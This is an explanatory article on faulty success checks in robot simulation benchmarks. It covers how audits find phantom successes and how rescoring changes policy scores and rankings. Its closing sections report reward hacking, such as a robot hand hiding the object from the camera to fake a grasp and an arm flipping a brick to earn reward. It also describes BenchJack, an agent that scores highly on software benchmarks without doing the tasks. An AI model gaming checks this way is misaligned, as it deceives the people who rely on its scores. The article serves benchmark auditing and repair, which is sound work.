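For each of the N goals, g is 1 if the goal holds at the end, p is 1 if the object is upright where that matters, and h is 1 if the robot didn't drop or mishandle it. The M extra terms, s, cover other objects the robot works with, such as a chopping board. In one example, a robot puts three appliances in a cabinet but leaves the door open, so Q is 3/4. It also dropped one on the way, so sQ is 2/4.

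In sQ, careful handling only multiplies credit for goals the robot has met, so it earns nothing by itself. In seQ, careful handling adds credit even when the robot has met no goals. In an example with six goals and two extra objects, a motionless robot drops neither object, so it would probably score at least 2/8, or 25%, without doing any of the chores.

The knocked bottle may also have landed in the bin by luck. A success rate partly averages out luck, and if a policy swept the bottle into the bin in 95 of 100 varied scenes, it would be strange to deny that it had a skill. A few lucky rolls are much weaker evidence, and they may not carry over to a physical robot. Chen and colleagues found that over 60% of the places in RoboTwin's code that create a movable object give it a default mass of 10 g, and a real bottle may not roll the way such a light one does.

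Whether knocking the bottle into the bin is a fair solution therefore depends first on the wording of the instruction. "Pick up the bottle and drop it in the bin" specifies two actions, and the robot did neither. If the instruction were "get the bottle into the bin", the same motion would satisfy it as long as nothing broke or spilled, and the original checker would be right to accept it.

Wording is an imperfect guide to what a task requires, though. A language model wrote RoboTwin's instruction templates to add variety, so "pick up" may be a deliberate requirement or just one of several ways to phrase the same task. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, from the flipped block to a celebrated move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised experts, and say there is no objective way to separate the good ones from the bad.

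Benchmark designers can at least state their requirements explicitly. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) specifies a goal for each task and, separately, constraints on the process, such as which tools the robot may use and what it must not damage. The robot may choose its own sequence of actions within those limits. Designers can therefore forbid knocking the bottle, and unless they do, there are no grounds for rejecting a result because the robot knocked it.

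### Which runs expose which errors

Running a motionless robot and a scripted expert doesn't reveal most of these errors. A script that deliberately skips or spoils one step the instruction requires is often a more useful test. The success check should reject that run, so a pass suggests a fault in the check.

Testing a success check with a scripted expert can hide a fault in the check. According to the *RoboTwin 2.0* page in the documentation of LeRobot, Hugging Face's robot-learning library, the checker for RoboTwin's "open laptop" task reads a variable that only the scripted expert sets, so it works when the expert runs but breaks when a policy does. Running a motionless robot through the ordinary evaluation would reveal this at once.

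Detecting silent failures requires another kind of run, in which a script completes the task in an unusual but valid way, such as placing the digit 8 rotated by a half turn. The entries below are inferences from how each error works, not results from the audits.

| Error | Motionless robot | Deliberately incomplete script | Scripted expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene starts complete | Yes | Yes, but the script's motion may hide the reason for the pass | No, it should pass anyway |
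| Missing condition | Only if the remaining conditions hold without any action | Yes, if it skips the untested step | No |
| Proxy signal, phantom success | Rarely | Yes, if it satisfies the proxy and stops | Only if someone compares the time of the pass with the time of release |
| Proxy signal, silent failure | No | No | Only if it uses partial gripper commands |
| Loose geometry | Only if the object starts inside the oversized region | Yes, if it aims for the edge of the region | No |
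| Transient success | Only if objects fall or roll through an accepted position | Yes, if it leaves the object unstable | Rarely |
| Unstated requirement | No | No | Only if it does the task differently from the demonstrations |
| Success by accident | Only if the object moves on its own | Yes, if it pushes the object instead of grasping it | No |
| Instruction disagrees with checker | Rarely | Yes, if it skips what the instruction asks and does what the checker tests | Yes, if someone compares its motion with the instruction |

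## How are the errors found that simple baselines miss?

A motionless robot tests a checker only on the starting scene, and a scripted expert tests it only on one finished scene and the path to it. Most phantom successes occur in intermediate states that neither baseline reaches. For example, to expose the rule that accepts a mouse in mid-air, a script has to send the open command while the mouse is still high above the stand. Few people would script that motion unless they already suspected the rule.

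*DexEngine* (2026), a system that turns recordings of people into robot training data, screens its scenes with two controls of this kind. Its developers use a scene only if the reference motion passes the success rule and an object held still in its first-frame position fails. A rule that only required the object to rise by a millimetre would probably pass this screening. The developers wrote a much stricter rule for picking and placing, which requires a hand to hold the object up with more than 1 newton of force for at least 0.3 seconds, but the two controls would not have revealed a weaker one.

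A motionless robot would reveal few of the known faults. Chen and colleagues list 22 bugs in seven benchmarks and describe only one task, RoboCasa's ArrangeDrinkware, as already complete at the start.

### Turning a suspicion into a scene

Song and colleagues found the 61 checker defects with SimAudit, an automated pipeline that uses a large language model as an agent that can write programs, run them and react to the results. For each task, the agent receives the instruction templates, the checker and every function it calls, the evaluation loop, and the scripted expert, if there is one.

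The agent first writes down what the task requires, based only on the instruction, and then what the checker accepts, based only on the code. Song and colleagues ask for separate descriptions so that the code doesn't influence how the agent interprets the task. The separation is imperfect because the same agent can see all the material.

Next, the agent proposes up to four scenes in which the two descriptions disagree. Each proposal includes the verdict it expects from the checker, the opposite judgement it expects from a person, the line of code responsible, and a way to build the scene. For the task of placing an object on a stand, it proposed these four:

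- The robot holds the object above the stand and never sets it down.
- The gripper receives the open command while its fingers are still closed.
- The robot sets the object down off-centre but within the tolerance.
- The robot pushes the stand along with the object.

Each proposal is an untested claim about code, so the agent writes a short program to test it in the unmodified simulator. The program can run the scripted expert or single robot motions under simulated physics, set a gripper command, move an object and let it settle, and read the checker's output. If the scene doesn't come out as intended, the agent revises the program and tries again.

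A matching verdict isn't enough either, because the agent that made the prediction also wrote the test. A program might report that a standing bottle is lying down because the 3D model's axis points the other way. SimAudit therefore reruns each successful test with cameras aimed at the objects. They take pictures at the first accepted step, again after a short wait, whenever the verdict changes, and at the end. A separate vision-language model reviews the pictures with the instruction and the checker's verdict at each moment. It isn't given the code, so the checker's logic cannot influence its judgement of whether the robot did the task.

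### Yield and cost

Across 142 tasks, the agent made 568 proposals. The checker returned the predicted verdict in 183 cases, and after the review and the removal of duplicates, 61 distinct defects remained. Song and colleagues break down the review for RoboTwin 2.0, where 91 candidates reached it:

| Reviewer's label | Meaning | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The pictures show the predicted disagreement in a scene that a robot could reach | 32 (31 defects and one repeat) |
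| Unrealistic | The checker behaves as predicted, but only in a scene made by teleporting an object | 37 |
| Wrong | The pictures contradict the claim, or the accepted scene is a reasonable success | 19 |
| Not shown | The pictures do not show the claimed scene | 3 |

On average, the audit cost $0.78 in language-model calls and took 18 minutes per task, including simulator time. That comes to about $111 and 43 hours for all 142 tasks, or less than $2 per defect, not counting the work of the people who checked the results.

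The 18 defects that Song and colleagues report for RoboCasa365 probably come from about a seventh of its 365 tasks. They describe the search as covering every task in the three benchmarks, but RoboTwin 2.0 has 50 tasks and RoboDojo has 42 in simulation, which leaves only 50 for RoboCasa365.

### Why teleported scenes don't count

A test program can teleport an object by writing new coordinates for it. This can produce physically impossible scenes, such as two objects occupying the same space. A checker may accept such a scene, but the flaw never affects a score if no robot can produce the scene. Song and colleagues count a scene only if the robot's motions produce it under simulated physics, or if an object settles into that position after the program releases it.

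This standard requires a scene to be physically possible, not likely. RoboCasa365 counts an upside-down mug under a coffee machine's spout as ready for coffee. A mug can stand that way, but a policy trained on upright mugs may never place one upside down.

The rule may also discard real problems. In the 37 "unrealistic" RoboTwin cases, the checker behaved as the agent had predicted. A robot might reach some of those scenes, or similar ones, by a route the agent didn't find.

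### How many defects did the audit miss?

Two annotators independently examined all 61 defects and agreed each time that the checker's verdict was wrong. They also examined a random sample of 50 of the roughly 120 candidates that the review had rejected, and found no real defects. If six or more of the rejected candidates had been real, the sample would have included at least one about 96% of the time, so the reviewer probably discarded very few real defects.

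That is reassuring, because models are generally unreliable judges of robot behaviour. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of them on recordings of robot attempts. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5, and the models tended to answer "success" when the evidence was unclear. A reviewer with that bias would tend to accept phantom successes as real. SimAudit's reviewer has an easier task because it gets pictures from several angles at the important moments.

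These checks show that the reported defects are real, but not what share of all defects the audit found. Nobody checked the 385 proposals for which the checker did not return the predicted verdict. Some may have failed because the agent misread the code, and others because it could not build the scene. The limit of four proposals per task probably mattered too. The agent reached it on all 142 tasks, for a total of 568 proposals, and a fifth or sixth might have found more defects.

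The audits by Chen and colleagues and by Song and colleagues probably each missed faults that the other found. In the earlier audit, Chen and colleagues describe five RoboTwin tasks in which the checker requires something that the instruction leaves out. Song and colleagues also report five RoboTwin defects with this cause, but two are in tasks outside the earlier five, one with a pair of bottles and one with a stapler. At least two of the earlier five tasks are therefore missing from their group, though Song and colleagues may have assigned them to another cause, such as the gripper command.

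Auditors of software benchmarks have measured more directly how many known errors their methods find. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, compared their tool's findings with repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, had proposed independently. The findings matched 14 of the 21 issues exactly (67%), or 17 (81%) if partial matches count. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, used five language models to look for contradictions between each task's instruction, reference solution, scoring code and software environment. Together the models found 20 of the 24 issues that experts had independently corrected in a bioinformatics benchmark.

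SimAudit could be tested the same way. Chen and colleagues published their list of RoboTwin bugs before SimAudit appeared, so someone could count how many of the checker faults on it SimAudit finds without access to the list. The estimate would be rough at best, because the list has only nine bugs and not all of them are in checkers, but there is currently no estimate.

### Starting from a suspicious score

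Chen and colleagues started with existing policies and studied methods that speed up a VLA by skipping or reusing some of its computation. The faster version only approximates the original, so they had little reason to expect it to perform better. Yet when the task was to drop bottles into a bin, π0.5 succeeded in 24% of attempts and two accelerated versions of it succeeded in 28%.

A gap of four points can easily be due to chance, and Chen and colleagues treat it as a reason to investigate rather than as evidence of a fault. They first check that both versions were tested with the same scene, instruction and settings. Then they look for pairs of runs that started identically but received different verdicts.

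For each pair, they plot the recorded paths of the object and the robot's hand, together with the gripper's state. They also draw the region that the checker accepts and mark when it registered a pass. The knocked bottle described earlier stands out in such a plot because it enters the region with no gripper above it. They watch video only where the plot looks wrong, because recording every run is slow. On one type of graphics card, recording raised the average time per run from 86 to 160 seconds.

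When a plot suggests a problem, researchers read the code and have experts confirm the fault. They then look for the same fault in other tasks that share the template, loader or checker, and in the equivalent parts of other benchmarks.

This last step matters because a suspicious gain appears only when a fault affects two versions of a policy differently. If a checker wrongly passed both versions equally often, the fault would produce no gain to investigate. However, a fault found this way has already affected a trained policy, whereas SimAudit can report a defect that no policy has encountered.

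### The 22 bugs and four design limitations

Chen and colleagues call a flaw a bug if the benchmark does not do what its designers intended. They sort the 22 bugs into three categories:

| Category | What goes wrong | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Task consistency | The instruction, the demonstrations and the checker disagree about the task | 9 |
| Initialisation | The policy receives the wrong text, or the scene does not fit the task | 6 |
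| Reproducibility | Runs that should be identical differ in their scene, instruction, images or scoring | 7 |

Requiring the shoe to point left is a task consistency bug. Initialisation bugs arise before the robot moves. For example, RoboDojo's "organize table" task asks the robot to put the remaining objects in a drawer even though there are none on the table.

LIBERO-Plus builds some instructions from file names, which leaves camera settings or scene numbers in the text the policy receives. On one group of tasks with altered camera positions, π0.5's success rate rose from 84.3% to 92.4% after Chen and colleagues removed the extra text. The extra text apparently caused some of the failures that had looked like sensitivity to the camera.

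Reproducibility bugs can affect results just as much. LIBERO does not specify which version of its physics engine, MuJoCo, to install, and different versions produce slightly different images. On one task, picking up a bowl, π0.5 succeeded in 62% of attempts with version 3.8.1 and 88% with version 3.3.2. In RoboTwin, the seed does not fix the wording of the instruction, so two policies can receive different instructions for the same scene.

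SimAudit would probably miss most of the bugs in the last two categories. It compares an instruction with a checker, and both can be correct while the loader delivers the wrong text or the images change with a software update.

The four design limitations leave out something important even though the benchmark works as its designers built it. Two concern lenient checkers. Some test only where an object ends up, and some depend on a single fixed tolerance. The other two concern physics. For example, many objects are far too light, such as RoboTwin's hammer, which weighs 1 g instead of a realistic 600 g or so.

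The simulator also smooths out jerky commands. Chen and colleagues measured jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, for an accelerated policy on a task with two bottles. In simulation, the arm's average jerk was 0.92 times that of the original policy, but on a physical robot it was 1.43 times as high, a difference that a success rate from the simulator would not show.

### Narrow passes and near misses

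Another way to decide which runs to watch is to measure how narrowly each one passed or failed. Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026), in *SPECOLA*, do this by giving each of the checker's conditions a margin:

```
margin of a condition = limit − measured value
margin of the goal    = smallest margin among its conditions
```

An attempt passes if its margin is positive and fails if it is negative. In one LIBERO task, the robot has to put two mugs on two plates, with the centre of each mug less than 30 mm from the centre of its plate. π0.5 failed 5 of 50 attempts, each by no more than 4 mm. Mensah and Kress-Gazit looked at those five attempts and found both mugs resting on their plates each time, so the attempts were silent failures.

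They also tested whether passes last by rerunning the 47 attempts in which OpenVLA-OFT had passed the same task and letting the policy act for one more second. The goal held throughout that second in only 16 runs. In one run, the mug had touched the plate while still in the gripper, and the robot then lifted it by 26.5 mm. Some of the other 31 runs might still have ended well, because the mug may have moved only briefly.

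The method takes little effort and works well for finding errors in tolerances and timing. It is less useful when the checker is missing a condition, because the margin is calculated only from the conditions the checker has. A mouse held directly above the centre of its stand would pass the distance test by the full 3 cm, so the run would not be flagged for viewing.

### Audits of software agents

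Automated auditing is more advanced for software agents than for robots. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) introduced BenchJack, a tool that audits a benchmark by trying to get a high score without doing any of the tasks. A coding agent first maps how the benchmark runs and scores its tests, then searches for eight kinds of flaw that recur in past incidents, and finally builds a working demonstration. This must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only the information and actions available to a model under test.

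Wang, Li and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten benchmarks in areas such as programming, web browsing and desktop use. BenchJack found 219 flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving any tasks.

A second agent, paired with BenchJack, repairs the benchmark after each successful demonstration. On four benchmarks with a sound basic design, three rounds reduced the share of vulnerable tasks to below 10%, and to zero on two of those benchmarks. Several others stayed vulnerable after a repair because their basic design was flawed. For example, some ran the agent and the scorer in the same place.

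With BenchJack, the score alone proves the flaw. If a program gets full marks without attempting any task, nobody needs to judge its work. A robot audit lacks this advantage. For example, a robot that has carried a mouse to a stand has done part of the job, so someone has to look at the scene and decide whether it did enough.

The auditor also has to produce that scene first. A robot has to grasp the object, carry it and stop at the right moment, and the object may slip or roll on the way. Reloading a saved scene instead is unreliable because RoboTwin's physics engine cannot restore touching objects exactly. Zhou and colleagues also had to restore the last gripper command separately, because RoboTwin's checkers read it. Chen and colleagues report that in some RoboCasa tasks, reloading a saved success can turn it into a failure, because the checker uses target positions from a different scene.

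An audit that only reads files avoids all this. Tu and colleagues used five models to audit 50 bioinformatics tasks for less than $15, or $0.30 per task. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues audited 34,285 tasks in 168 benchmarks and reported major issues in 25.7% of them, but they did not include robot benchmarks. For robots, reading alone would have produced a much less reliable list. SimAudit's agent had read all the relevant code when it made its 568 proposals, but only about one in nine led to a distinct, confirmed defect.

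## Do faulty checks change the scores and rankings of real policies?

A defect in a checker changes a published score only if trained policies reach the scenes the checker misjudges. To find out how often they do, Song and colleagues repaired the defects SimAudit found, ran released policies on all three benchmarks, and scored every rollout with both the original and the repaired checker. Because both checkers judged the same rollouts, random variation between runs can't explain a difference between the two scores.

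The rollouts continued after the original checker's first success, so a policy could still pass the repaired checker later. For example, a policy that opens its gripper slightly too early still succeeds if the mouse then lands on the stand and stays there for a second.

These are the results for some of the policies. The last column gives the share of all rollouts on which the two checkers disagreed.

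| Benchmark | Policy | Original | Repaired | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | LingBot-VA | 93.1% | 90.0% | 3.1% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | Evo-1 | 68.3% | 65.5% | 5.2% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | X-VLA | 64.9% | 61.6% | 4.7% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | π0.5 | 46.2% | 42.3% | 5.6% |
| RoboCasa365 | GR00T N1.5, all training data | 41.2% | 38.8% | 2.4% |
| RoboCasa365 | GR00T N1.5, 30% of the data | 37.7% | 33.8% | 5.4% |
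| RoboDojo | Rex-M1 | 35.5% | 40.0% | 4.5% |
| RoboDojo | VPP | 30.0% | 39.1% | 9.1% |

Rescoring lowered scores on RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboCasa365 and raised them on RoboDojo, as expected from the mix of defects in each benchmark. The RoboTwin scores cover all 50 tasks. On the other two benchmarks, Song and colleagues rescored only tasks with known defects, 13 on RoboCasa365 and 11 on RoboDojo, so those figures do not describe the whole suite. VPP gained 9.1 points on the 11 RoboDojo tasks, which would be about 2.4 points over all 42 simulated tasks if the other 31 have no defects. That gain also reflects only ten more successful rollouts, from 33 to 43 out of 110.

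### Errors that cancel

The change in a score understates how many verdicts were wrong. On RoboTwin, the repaired checkers removed 42 of Evo-1's successes and added 13, so its total fell by 29 although 55 verdicts changed.

Averaging over tasks also hides large changes on individual tasks. In RoboTwin's "click bell" task, the robot has to press a bell, but the original checker accepts a gripper that stops just above it. Under the corrected checker, π0.5 lost all its successes because its gripper never touched the bell. X-VLA fell from 95% to 20%, and LingBot-VA kept all its successes. Because this is one of 50 tasks in the average, X-VLA's 75-point drop lowered its overall score by only 1.5 points.

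LingBot-VA's clean record on the bell comes from very few attempts. Its eight reversed verdicts are 3.1% of its rollouts, which implies about 260 rollouts in total, or five per task. The other policies had about four times as many.

The opposite error occurs in "move stapler pad", where the robot has to put a stapler on a mat. The original checker gave Evo-1 no successes, but the repaired checker passed most of its attempts. The original checker rejected attempts in which the stapler was on the mat but turned a few degrees from a direction that the instruction doesn't mention.

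Across the five RoboTwin policies, 205 verdicts changed, for these reasons:

| Reason | Verdicts |
|---|---|
| The gripper pressed a bell, alarm clock or stapler without touching it | 92 |
| The success did not last | 50 |
| The original checker rejected finished work | 30 |
| The original checker left out a condition | 18 |
| The original checker judged a grasp from the gripper command | 15 |

None of these categories covers an object that was still in the gripper when the original checker accepted it. The mouse in mid-air is the most striking defect, but it seems to have had little effect on these policies' scores, probably because they usually went on to release the object. The test itself may also partly explain why some of the 50 successes didn't last. The policies kept acting after the benchmark would normally have stopped them, so they could have disturbed objects they had already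 placed.

### Why the rankings held

Song and colleagues found the same ranking before and after the repairs on all three benchmarks. A repair changes the order of two policies only if the checker treated them differently enough:

```
reported gap = true gap + (error of A − error of B)
```

Here a policy's error is its reported success rate minus its true success rate. If the repaired scores are correct, the errors on RoboTwin ranged from 2.7 to 3.9 points, so no two policies' errors differed by more than 1.2 points. Only LingBot-VLA 2.0 and LingBot-VA had scores that close together. LingBot-VLA 2.0 led by 0.8 points, and the repairs lowered both scores by 3.1 points. The repairs therefore had almost no chance of changing the order.

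On RoboDojo, the errors differed by up to 8 points, but the ranking did not change. Rex-M1 led VPP by 39 successes to 33 under the original checkers and by only 44 to 43 under the repaired ones.

### Reversals among versions of one policy

Chen and colleagues did find reversals. They compared π0.5 with three faster versions of itself. DP-Cache reuses stored results and recomputes them on every fifth step (the "fast" setting) or every second step ("slow"), while ProbeFlow takes fewer steps to compute each stretch of motion. The original π0.5 is the baseline here. The table gives success rates before and after four corrections:

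| Task and correction | Baseline | DP-Cache, fast | DP-Cache, slow | ProbeFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place Shoe: accept a shoe facing either way | 65 → 74% | 68 → 69% | 66 → 67% | 68 → 69% |
| Put Bottles Dustbin: require the gripper above the bin | 24 → 24% | 26 → 22% | 28 → 22% | 28 → 22% |
| LIBERO-PRO Spatial-Task: give the right instruction | 0.4 → 53.2% | 0.4 → 52.8% | 0.6 → 52.2% | 0.6 → 52.2% |
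| Place Fan: use realistic masses | 40 → 38% | 61 → 33% | 51 → 38% | 59 → 34% |

On Place Shoe, the baseline moves from 3 points behind the fast version to 5 points ahead. Whether 5 points mean anything depends on results that the paper doesn't give. Jiang and colleagues show how to work out what a published gap can prove. When two policies run on the same scenes, only the scenes where one passes and the other fails count as evidence. For a single task, their test is roughly:

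```
z = (scenes only A passes − scenes only B passes)
    / √(scenes on which A and B disagree)
```

Suppose there were 100 scenes, as the whole-number percentages suggest. The numerator is then 5, but the two versions could disagree on anywhere from 5 to 57 scenes, so z could be anywhere from 2.2 down to 0.7. The usual threshold is about 1.6, so we can't tell from the two percentages which version is better.

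The bottle task gives better evidence of a biased checker. The new condition can only remove successes, and it left the baseline's score unchanged but lowered each faster version's score by 4 to 6 points. The original checker had therefore favoured the faster versions, whether or not the final difference between 24% and 22% is meaningful.

Chen and colleagues report bug repairs for seven RoboTwin tasks. In all seven, at least one faster version beat the baseline before the repair, and the baseline led afterwards by 1 to 5 points. The faster versions' leads before the repairs mean little, because Chen and colleagues looked for tasks on which a faster version did better. The baseline's lead after the repairs is harder to dismiss, because if the four versions were equally good and the tasks independent, a given version would lead on all seven about once in 16,000 times. One would also expect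 the baseline to lead, since the faster versions only approximate it.

### An instruction for the wrong task

Fixing a fault in the loader produced the largest change in the table. LIBERO-PRO's Spatial-Task subset changes what the robot has to do, but the loader took the instruction from a file name that nobody had updated. Policies received the old instruction while the checker tested the new task. Once Chen and colleagues corrected the instruction, the baseline's success rate rose from 0.4% to 53.2%.

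They describe this as a move from last place to first, and a survey, *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), repeats the description. It is accurate but is of little use for comparing the methods, because the differences between versions are too small to support either ranking. The rates move in steps of 0.2 points, which suggests 500 attempts per version. Each version would then have had two or three successes before the correction and between 261 and 266 after it.

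The rise undermines some of the evidence that policies can't cope with a changed task, because a policy that followed the old instruction perfectly would have failed the new check. The baseline's score also rose from 0% to 10.6% and from 8.6% to 20.0% on two other subsets with changed tasks. Those scores are still low, so the wrong instructions explain only part of the failures there. On three subsets with moved objects, the corrections raised the baseline's score by 5 points at most, so it still handles new positions poorly.

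### Heavier objects

RoboTwin gives the fan in its Place Fan task a mass of 10 g. A gripper can hold a fan that light by its edge, but the same grasp slips when the fan weighs 600 g. With realistic masses, the fast version of DP-Cache fell from 61% to 33%, while the baseline fell only from 40% to 38%. The baseline therefore went from 21 points behind the fast version to 5 points ahead, though the slow version tied with the baseline.

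Correcting the fan's mass changes the task, not the checker, and the policies had learned from demonstrations with the light fan. When Chen and colleagues trained the baseline further on 100 demonstrations with the heavier fan, its score rose from 38% to 53%, and the score of the fast version built on it rose from 33% to 45%. The low scores after the correction therefore partly reflect training on the wrong mass.

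The effect is much larger on a task where the robot hits a block with a hammer. Giving the hammer a realistic mass cut the baseline's score from 79% to 27% and the three faster versions' scores from 82–87% to 19–22%. The correction doesn't always favour the baseline. When the robot had to push a plate in LIBERO, all four versions scored 100% with the original mass, but with a realistic mass the baseline scored 86% and the fast version 90%.

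### Why the two audits disagree

The two sets of results are compatible. Song and colleagues compared dissimilar policies on averages over 10 to 50 tasks. Most gaps between the policies were wide, and a defect in one task could hardly move the average. Chen and colleagues compared near-identical policies one task at a time, so a defect that affected one version slightly more than another could change their order. Chance can also change the order. *AnyRank* (2026), which presents a method for ranking policies from limited trials, points out that a few lucky successes can reverse the order of two closely matched policies.

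Chen and colleagues also began with tasks that had suspicious results, which makes reversals more likely by chance. If they picked a task partly because the baseline had been unlucky there, its score would tend to rise in a second run. This can affect corrections to instructions or masses, which need new rollouts, but not checker repairs scored on the same recordings. The baseline's bad luck alone probably doesn't explain the Place Fan reversal, though, because most of it came from a 28-point fall in the fast version's score.

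Even a ranking of dissimilar policies may be unstable. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) tested ten VLAs on LIBERO-Plus before and after removing stray camera settings and scene numbers from its instructions. Eight changed by at most 8.2 points on any of the four suites. The other two, both versions of SmolVLA, gained between 17.7 and 51.7 points. One of them rose from 7.3% to 59.0% on the LIBERO-Object variants, despite having had further training on LIBERO-Plus data. An error that large can easily outweigh a real difference between two models.

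The same could happen with unstated requirements. A policy trained on a benchmark's demonstrations can meet such a requirement by copying the motion, but a system that has only the instruction has to guess. In *OpenRUA* (2026), a general-purpose AI agent controls a robot by writing programs, without training on the tasks. In 14 of its failures, it pulled a drawer open by 62 to 136 mm and stopped, but the checker required more than 140 mm.

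The developers used an AI model to sort 413 of the agent's failures by cause. *When the World Is the Test Suite* attributes 79 of them to a criterion that the instruction did not state and 19 to a checker that contradicted the instruction, which together make up 24% of the failures. Nobody has rescored those runs alongside a trained policy's, but the benchmarks probably underrate this kind of agent more than they underrate a policy that learned from the demonstrations.

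### Failures caused by the physics engine

Repairing a checker does not help when the simulator gets the physics wrong. In one RoboTwin run, LingBot-VA put a can in a basket and let go. With no part of the robot touching it, the can sped up from 0.2 to 22 m/s within one physics step and flew out. The checker correctly recorded that the can was not in the basket.

Zhou and colleagues built SimuGuard, a tool published in October 2026, to detect such events, which they call contact artifacts. It records every physics step and flags an object that suddenly moves faster than gravity or the robot's contact can explain. They traced the flying cans to one constant in PhysX, RoboTwin's physics engine:

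1. PhysX divides the can and the basket into small pieces and searches for the closest points between two pieces, using triangles.
2. It discards a triangle with corners a, b and c as too thin if |ab × ac|² is at most 2⁻²³, with lengths in metres. This limit ignores the scale of the objects. A right triangle with two sides of 1.8 cm gives 0.018⁴, or about 1.05 × 10⁻⁷, which is below the limit of 1.19 × 10⁻⁷.
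3. The search then stops early and can return the wrong points. In the cases that Zhou and colleagues traced, the pieces were typically 15 mm apart, but PhysX reported an overlap of about 2 cm.
4. PhysX removes the whole overlap in one step of 4 ms. Moving an object 21.5 mm in that time takes a speed of 5.4 m/s.

A later version of PhysX uses a limit of 2⁻⁴⁶. With that one change, the engine no longer reported any of the 20 recomputed false contacts, and it still reported four real ones. In new rollouts on five tasks where the robot places objects in thin-walled containers, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 attempts, up from 89, and its attempts with an artifact fell from 12 to 0. On 39 other tasks the repair made little difference, with 719 successes in 780 attempts, compared with 721 before.

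The artifacts also produce false successes, because a can that flies up may land back in the basket. To estimate the effect on recorded runs, Zhou and colleagues replayed each affected run with a limit on separation speed, as they had for the scripted expert. On the five tasks, 21 of LingBot-VA's 40 failures with an artifact became successes and 10 of its 19 successes with an artifact became failures, raising its success rate from 83.1% to 87.3%.

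The ranking of two policies can depend on how the artifacts are corrected. HyVLA, another VLA, led LingBot-VA by 90.0% to 83.1% in the original scores and by 91.0% to 87.3% after the replays. Leaving out the affected runs instead puts LingBot-VA ahead by 98.0% to 95.6%. This assumes that those runs would have been no harder than the rest.

Zhou and colleagues also compared five models in both versions of the engine with their results on a physical two-armed robot. Each model made 100 attempts per engine and 30 on the robot:

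| Model | Successes on the robot | Repaired engine | Original engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 24 | 98% | 89% |
| InternVLA-A1 | 23 | 98% | 86% |
| LingBot-VLA | 21 | 95% | 82% |
| HyVLA | 20 | 94% | 90% |
| StarVLA | 10 | 71% | 60% |

After the repair, the rank correlation with the physical robot, where 1 means an identical order, rose from 0.40 to 0.97, but this increase depends on very small differences between models. The top four are within four successes of each other on the robot. In a further 200 attempts in the repaired engine, HyVLA succeeded 196 times, which brings its total to 290 of 300, or 96.7%. That would put it ahead of LingBot-VLA and lower the correlation to about 0.87. The removal of false contacts is therefore better evidence for the repair than the new ranking.

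On RoboDojo, which also runs on PhysX, correcting for artifacts did not change the ranking of the eight models. The largest score change was about one point.

The engine fault lowers LingBot-VA's RoboTwin score, and the checker faults raise it by a similar amount. Leaving out the runs with artifacts raises its average over all 50 tasks from 90.8% to 93.0%, while the checker repairs by Song and colleagues lowered it from 93.1% to 90.0%. The two audits used separate runs, and neither applied the other's correction. Because the two errors offset each other, the original score may be close to correct, even though several percent of the verdicts are wrong.

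## What happens when policies are trained against a check, or a model is the judge?

The policies in these audits had mostly learned from demonstrations, so any that passed a faulty check did so by accident. Using the same check as a training reward makes those accidents more frequent. This is Goodhart's law in its strict sense, where optimisation itself leads the policy to exploit differences between the check and the task.

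### Two cases from 2017

In one well-known case, people were the judges. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots without a hand-written reward. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network called a reward model learned to predict their choices:

```
P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2))
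```

Here R1 and R2 are the total rewards the model predicts for the two clips. The policy was then trained to maximize this predicted reward.

OpenAI's 2017 post *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand in front of the camera, where it blocked the view of the object and looked as if it had taken hold. The raters couldn't judge depth from the image. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the image as depth cues.

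In the other case, the judge was code. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego brick on another. The flipped block described earlier originally comes from this paper. The arm earned 0.25 per step while the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, on the assumption that only a held brick could be that high. But one version of the code calculated this reward from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to collect it by flipping the brick over.

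Another version of the reward produced an arm that held the brick and never stacked it. In a 150-step episode, holding the brick for 120 steps earns 30 points, while keeping it stacked for the last 100 steps earns at least 100, at 1 point per step. But letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began, so the arm had to lose some reward before it could earn the larger one. Popov and colleagues found these faults while designing the reward, and their final policy stacked the brick in 95.5% of 1,000 attempts.

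Anyone who watches the videos can see that none of these behaviours is a valid solution. The more recent cases are harder to judge.

### Reinforcement learning on pass or fail

*SimpleVLA-RL* (2025) trained a VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, with the success checkers of LIBERO and RoboTwin as the only reward. A rollout earns 1 if the checker passes it and 0 otherwise. The policy makes eight attempts from the same starting scene, and the training compares them:

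```
advantage = (reward − mean of the eight rewards)
            / standard deviation of the eight rewards
```

Training makes actions from attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, the method discards the scene because there is nothing to compare.

A false pass counts as much as a real one in this formula, and it counts most when passes are rare. A single pass among eight attempts has an advantage of about 2.5, while each of four passes among eight has an advantage of about 0.9. If a policy can't yet drop a bottle into a bin but occasionally knocks one in, as in the RoboTwin rollout described earlier, training would mainly reinforce the knocking. The method also leaves out the usual penalty for deviating from the original policy, so nothing keeps the robot close to the demonstrated motions.

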